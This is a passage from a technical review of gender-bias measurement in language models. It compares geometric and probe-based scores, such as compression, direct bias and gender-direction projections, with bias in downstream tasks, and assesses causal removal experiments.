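| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to remove much of the bias, but compression barely fell. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the layer that predicts the occupation, most of the bias came back. The compression score had correctly indicated that the model still held gender information. CEAT did not distinguish any of these models from the original.

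However, the probe had to predict the gender of the person in a biography, which words like "she" give away, so compression does not measure stereotype here. An untrained RoBERTa had a compression of 5.61, higher than that of the model trained on the original data. The scores also don't rank the models perfectly, since scrubbing and subsampling led to almost the same task bias after retraining despite very different compression.

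In a coreference task, the probe came much closer to measuring a stereotype, because it predicted the stereotypical gender of occupations it had not seen from sentences with the pronouns masked. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and cut the F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points. Compression correlated more strongly with task bias here than in the occupation task.

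*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows how much these correlations depend on the data used to compute the internal score. It repeated the analysis with compression measured on WinoBias, the set of coreference sentences, instead of on the task's own data, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). A probe for the stereotypes of occupation words and a probe for the gender of people in biographies measure different things, even when both scores have the same name.

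Sogancioglu and Kaya tested direct bias itself. They used four embeddings to train classifiers to recognise depression in hospital notes. They then copied 312 test notes and swapped the pronouns in the copies, so each pair differed only in the patient's stated gender. In one experiment, they removed or neutralised the pronouns in the training notes. The classifier could then learn nothing about "he" or "she" from its training labels, so any difference in its predictions for a pair had to come from the embedding.

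The table shows the results of that experiment. The ratio is the lower rate of missed depression divided by the higher one, so 1 means both genders have the same rate. The gender in brackets is the one that words for depression lean towards, or the one with fewer missed cases.

| Embedding | Direct bias | Ratio, support vector machine | Ratio, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-BERT | 0.04 (male) | 0.62 (male) | 0.92 (male) |
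| BERT | 0.02 (female) | 0.76 (female) | 1.00 |
| BioWordVec | 0.09 (male) | 0.72 (male) | 0.79 (male) |
| word2vec | 0.04 (female) | 0.36 (female) | 0.88 (female) |

Direct bias did not predict the size of the gap. With the support vector machine, word2vec has the largest gap, although its direct bias is slightly below its chance level. The direction of the lean did match the favoured gender in all seven cases with a gap. These matches are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be, because they come from only four embeddings, and four random guesses would all be right one time in sixteen.

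The gaps also depend on the classifier. For the same word2vec embedding, the ratio is 0.36 with one classifier and 0.88 with the other, so no score computed from the embedding alone could predict both.

### First names and predicted occupations

An and colleagues looked for the link inside language models, using the gender direction they had tested on first names. Four models had to predict a person's occupation from a biography. The researchers took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men for each of 28 occupations, blanked out the names and gendered pronouns, and inserted each of 470 first names into every biography. This made 3,553,200 prompts per model. Because every name appeared in the same biographies, differences in accuracy between names could only come from the names.

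Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave a different occupation when the name in a biography changed. For a pastor who wrote sports devotionals, it answered "pastor" with the names Luis and Logan but "journalist" with Alejandra and Margarete. For a dietitian, it answered "personal trainer" with Duc and Hunter but "dietitian" with Laquinta and Bonnie.

For each occupation, An and colleagues calculated two coefficients:

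- The bias coefficient is the correlation, across names, between the percentage of a name's bearers who are female and the share of biographies the model classifies correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors.
- The internal coefficient is the rank correlation between a name's projection on the gender direction and the probability that the model gives to the correct occupation. It uses the hidden state of the name's last occurrence in the prompt, averaged over the 270 biographies.

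If the projection accounts for the bias, the two coefficients should rise and fall together across occupations. Their rank correlation over the 28 occupations was 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.76 in Mistral-7B, 0.86 in OLMo-7B and 0.90 in Phi-3.5-mini.

These correlations are substantial, but An and colleagues still say that detecting bias reliably this way is challenging. The internal coefficient missed biased behaviour for some occupations, including "nurse" and "journalist", and gave false alarms for others, including "physician" and "accountant". An auditor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a model has no bias against male nurses.

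The internal coefficient also can't replace a task test, because computing it requires running the task. It uses the model's occupation probabilities, and the bias coefficient uses the answers that follow from those same probabilities, so some agreement between the two is built in. A harder test would be to predict each occupation's bias from vectors alone, for example from the projection of the word "dietitian".

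Neither coefficient measures how large a name's effect is. If accuracy rises steadily from 80% for the most male names to 81% for the most female ones, the bias coefficient is close to 1. It would be just as high if accuracy rose as steadily from 50% to 90%. Anyone assessing harm also needs the gap in percentage points.

### Removing the direction and watching the output

A correlation between projections and answers doesn't show that the answers depend on the projections. Both could follow from something else in the prompt. A causal test changes the projection while the model is running and leaves the prompt alone. Cyberey and colleagues did this by replacing every hidden state h at one layer with

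h′ = h + λ(h · v)v

where v is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. With λ = −1, the new state has no component along v. With λ = −2, the component keeps its size and changes sign, so a state on the female side moves equally far to the male side.

Each prompt contained a sentence about a person and asked for that person's gender. For each prompt, s is the probability of a female answer minus the probability of a male answer, and the bias score is the root mean square of s. The table gives the bias score before and after removing the direction, and the correlation between projections and s. The last column gives results for removing the simpler difference-of-means direction.

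| Model | Correlation | Score before | After removal | After removing the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
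| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The score fell in every model, so the answers do depend on this direction, but how much is harder to predict. Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same correlation of 0.98, but removing the direction almost eliminated the score in Mistral and only halved it in Llama. Later layers in Llama can probably recover gender from other directions. Across Cyberey and colleagues' eight models, the correlation itself correlates at only about 0.5 with the drop in the score and about 0.1 with the share of the score removed, although they call it a good indicator of how well removal works.

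One reason for caution about the size of these effects is that Cyberey and colleagues fitted the direction to the model's own answers, using hidden states from just before the model names a gender. That direction may largely be the one that makes the model produce "female" or "male" as its next word, in which case removing it would naturally change that word.

The second is that the bias score also counts correct answers as bias. About half of the sentences state a gender, through words like "she". A model that reads these perfectly and stays neutral on the others has an s of +1 or −1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. Its score is √0.5 = 0.71, which is higher than that of any model in the table. A score of 0.02 means that Mistral-Nemo-12B hardly favours either answer even when the sentence states the person's gender, so removal took away its ability to use that information along with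 any stereotype.

Two other tasks avoid part of this problem, although Cyberey and colleagues report them only for Qwen-1.8B, the smallest model. In the first, the model filled in a missing pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. Projections on the old direction had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for female or male pronouns. But most projections were positive, even for many sentences where the model preferred "he", and removing the direction did not properly correct the male preferences.

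With an offset of this kind, removal can move a state away from neutral, because it sets every projection to 0, which need not be the neutral point. If neutral sentences have a projection of +2 and a sentence where the model prefers "he" has +1, removal moves that sentence to 0, further from neutral. Cyberey and colleagues corrected for this by first subtracting the average hidden state of a third of the new sentences. With λ = −1.5, more of the preferences then moved close to zero, and with λ = −2 the pattern of preferences flipped. This reversal is stronger causal evidence than removal alone, because damage to the model could weaken a preference but would be unlikely to reverse it.

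In the second task, the model named a person's job from only a first name and a workplace, such as a hospital. Before removal, the titles with the largest differences between female and male names included "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare and "software engineer" in technology. Removing the direction narrowed most of the largest differences. The direction came from questions about gender and the outputs were job titles, so the result can't be a direct effect on the words "female" and "male". But some narrowing would be expected by chance, because the comparison covers the titles with the largest initial differences and the model's answers vary from run to run.

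van der Wal and colleagues also interpret their removal experiment as evidence of a causal link, but their sentence test measures hidden states and not decisions.

A more convincing test would combine the two approaches. The analyst would estimate the gender direction from gender pairs, without using the model's answers, and remove it while the model classifies biographies under different first names. Removing comparable random directions would show how much of the change comes from general damage to the model. The analyst should also check that the model still processes "she" correctly when the text contains it.

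### Names that can be decoded but have no visible effect

*It's How You Ask* added an instruction such as "Sign off as Mary" to requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. A probe could partly recover the name's gender, but the name had no significant effect on the length, vocabulary or readability of the replies. The paper concludes that the model encodes the gender cue without using it.

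The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. The probe used Llama-3.2-3B, but the paper's reported outputs come from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, so the probe result and the null result may come from different models. The probe may also have recognised individual names, because the study used only a short list of common ones. And a name could affect a choice between "nurse" and "doctor", as it did in the other experiments, without changing an email's readability.

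The paper ran a causal test on writing style rather than names. It took requests with many hedges and words like "we", and replaced their hidden states with the hidden states for more direct versions of the same requests. The model's predictions changed considerably. Because the swap replaces the whole hidden state, including everything else that differs between the two wordings, it doesn't isolate a gender direction.

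A study of social class provides better evidence that models can hold associations without using them in decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames that are either typical of the elite or simply common. When forced to guess, seven models associated the elite names with higher status, by up to 62 percentage points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored identical applicant profiles under both kinds of name. In five models, including Gemini, the difference in scores was within a limit set in advance for treating it as practically zero.

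Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated at 0.20 with the difference in decisions, which is not significant. The sample is too small to rule out a strong relationship, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The difference in decisions was also small, so there was little for any score to predict. The individual mismatches are more informative than the correlation, because they show that a model can make a strong association when asked and still not rely on it when better evidence is available. The study measured associations through the models' answers, so it doesn't show how well a geometric score would have predicted the decisions.

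### Side effects of removing one direction

Removing a direction may also change behaviour unrelated to gender. Chand and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) in ten models, and measured all four kinds each time. They used StereoSet, which compares the probability of a stereotypical sentence with that of an anti-stereotypical one. Two of their four methods remove a bias direction from the hidden states, either at the next-to-last layer or at the last five layers.

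Removal at one layer lowered the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 35% of runs, and removal at five layers lowered it in 42.5%. Random changes would lower the score about half the time, so neither version did better than chance. Across all four methods, a combined score for fairness and coherent language improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly on the other kinds of bias in 31.5%.

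Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlapping representations of gender, race, religion and profession. That is plausible, but the centring error may also have given them the wrong directions. They also estimated each direction from short phrases, averaging over all tokens, but applied it to whole sentences. The side effects are a reason to test models on unrelated tasks after removing any direction, but weak evidence about a well-estimated gender direction.

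### Whether bias carries over from one setting to another

Several recent studies report that "intrinsic" bias does carry over to tasks, but many of them use the term for a model's output probabilities instead of its vectors. Sivakumar and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. They compared the bias in the models' raw next-word probabilities with the bias after a prompt had set out the task. They measured bias for each of 40 occupations as the difference between how often the model chose it for male and for female pronouns. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or more in every model.

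A high correlation here means that the same occupations stay male or female, though the strength of the bias can change. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy without a prompt was 94.4% on sentences that fit a stereotype and 66.8% on sentences that went against one. With a few examples in the prompt, it was 99.6% and 94.1%, so the gap shrank from 27.6 points to 5.5. The study shows that one output measure can predict another very well when both use the same sentences and the same definition of bias. It provides no evidence that direct bias or cluster accuracy would do the same.

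Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, changed the models' bias rather than only measuring correlations with it. They retrained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying loans. They then trained the models to make predictions about income, employment and credit from personal data. Gender fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons.

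But most improvements were small. In Llama-3.1-8B, retraining cut the gap between the two answers by 89%, from 0.560 to 0.059. On the income task, the gender difference in error rates fell by only 7%, from 0.300 to 0.280, and on the credit task it rose from 0.130 to 0.240. The task data also contain gender differences, which the model can learn again. Retraining also changed all the model's weights, so the improvement can't be traced to any particular direction.

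### Why the correlations are often weak

Mismatched concepts are the best-supported explanation for why scores fail to predict what a model does. With the models unchanged, matching the WEAT words to the coreference task raised the correlation, and moving the probe to a different dataset eliminated it. Matching the words did not help with hate speech, however. A program can treat tweets about women differently for reasons that have little to do with which words lie close to "she".

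Measurement noise also weakens correlations. If the true correlation between two quantities is R, and the reliabilities of their measurements are a and b, the expected correlation between the measurements is R√(ab). If R is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, researchers would find a correlation of about 0.4. Reliabilities this low are plausible for scores based on a single gender pair and for task gaps based on a few dozen errors. More gender pairs, more test sentences and repeated training runs would reduce the noise. Noise can't explain a negative correlation that persists in large samples.

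Tasks can also miss bias that the vectors reflect, so a model with a high geometric score and a low task score could still be biased. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, asked models for the likely gender of someone who had walked past a place like a cosmetics store. Concepts stereotyped as female raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, although they implied nothing about the person. Most tests attach the stereotyped word to the person and would not detect this effect.

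The remaining explanation is that models encode gender without using it. The surname study makes this plausible for the kind of decision it tested, and Orgad and colleagues show how it can happen. Their subsampled model still encoded gender, but its last layer mostly didn't use it. Retraining only that layer brought the bias back, so unused information may matter again when someone adapts the model to a new task.

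High probe accuracy alone does not establish this explanation. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were asked to reason step by step before answering questions about gender stereotypes. Some models declined to guess more often, but probes on the hidden states of three Qwen models still worked well, and the paper concluded that bias remained inside the models. The probes predicted whether the model would choose the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or "unknown" answer. Hidden states should contain that information in any model, biased or not, because the model computes its answer from them. To show that a model encodes a stereotype without using it, the analyst has to find the stereotype with a probe that doesn't rely on the model's answers, then change its representation and observe that the decisions stay the same.
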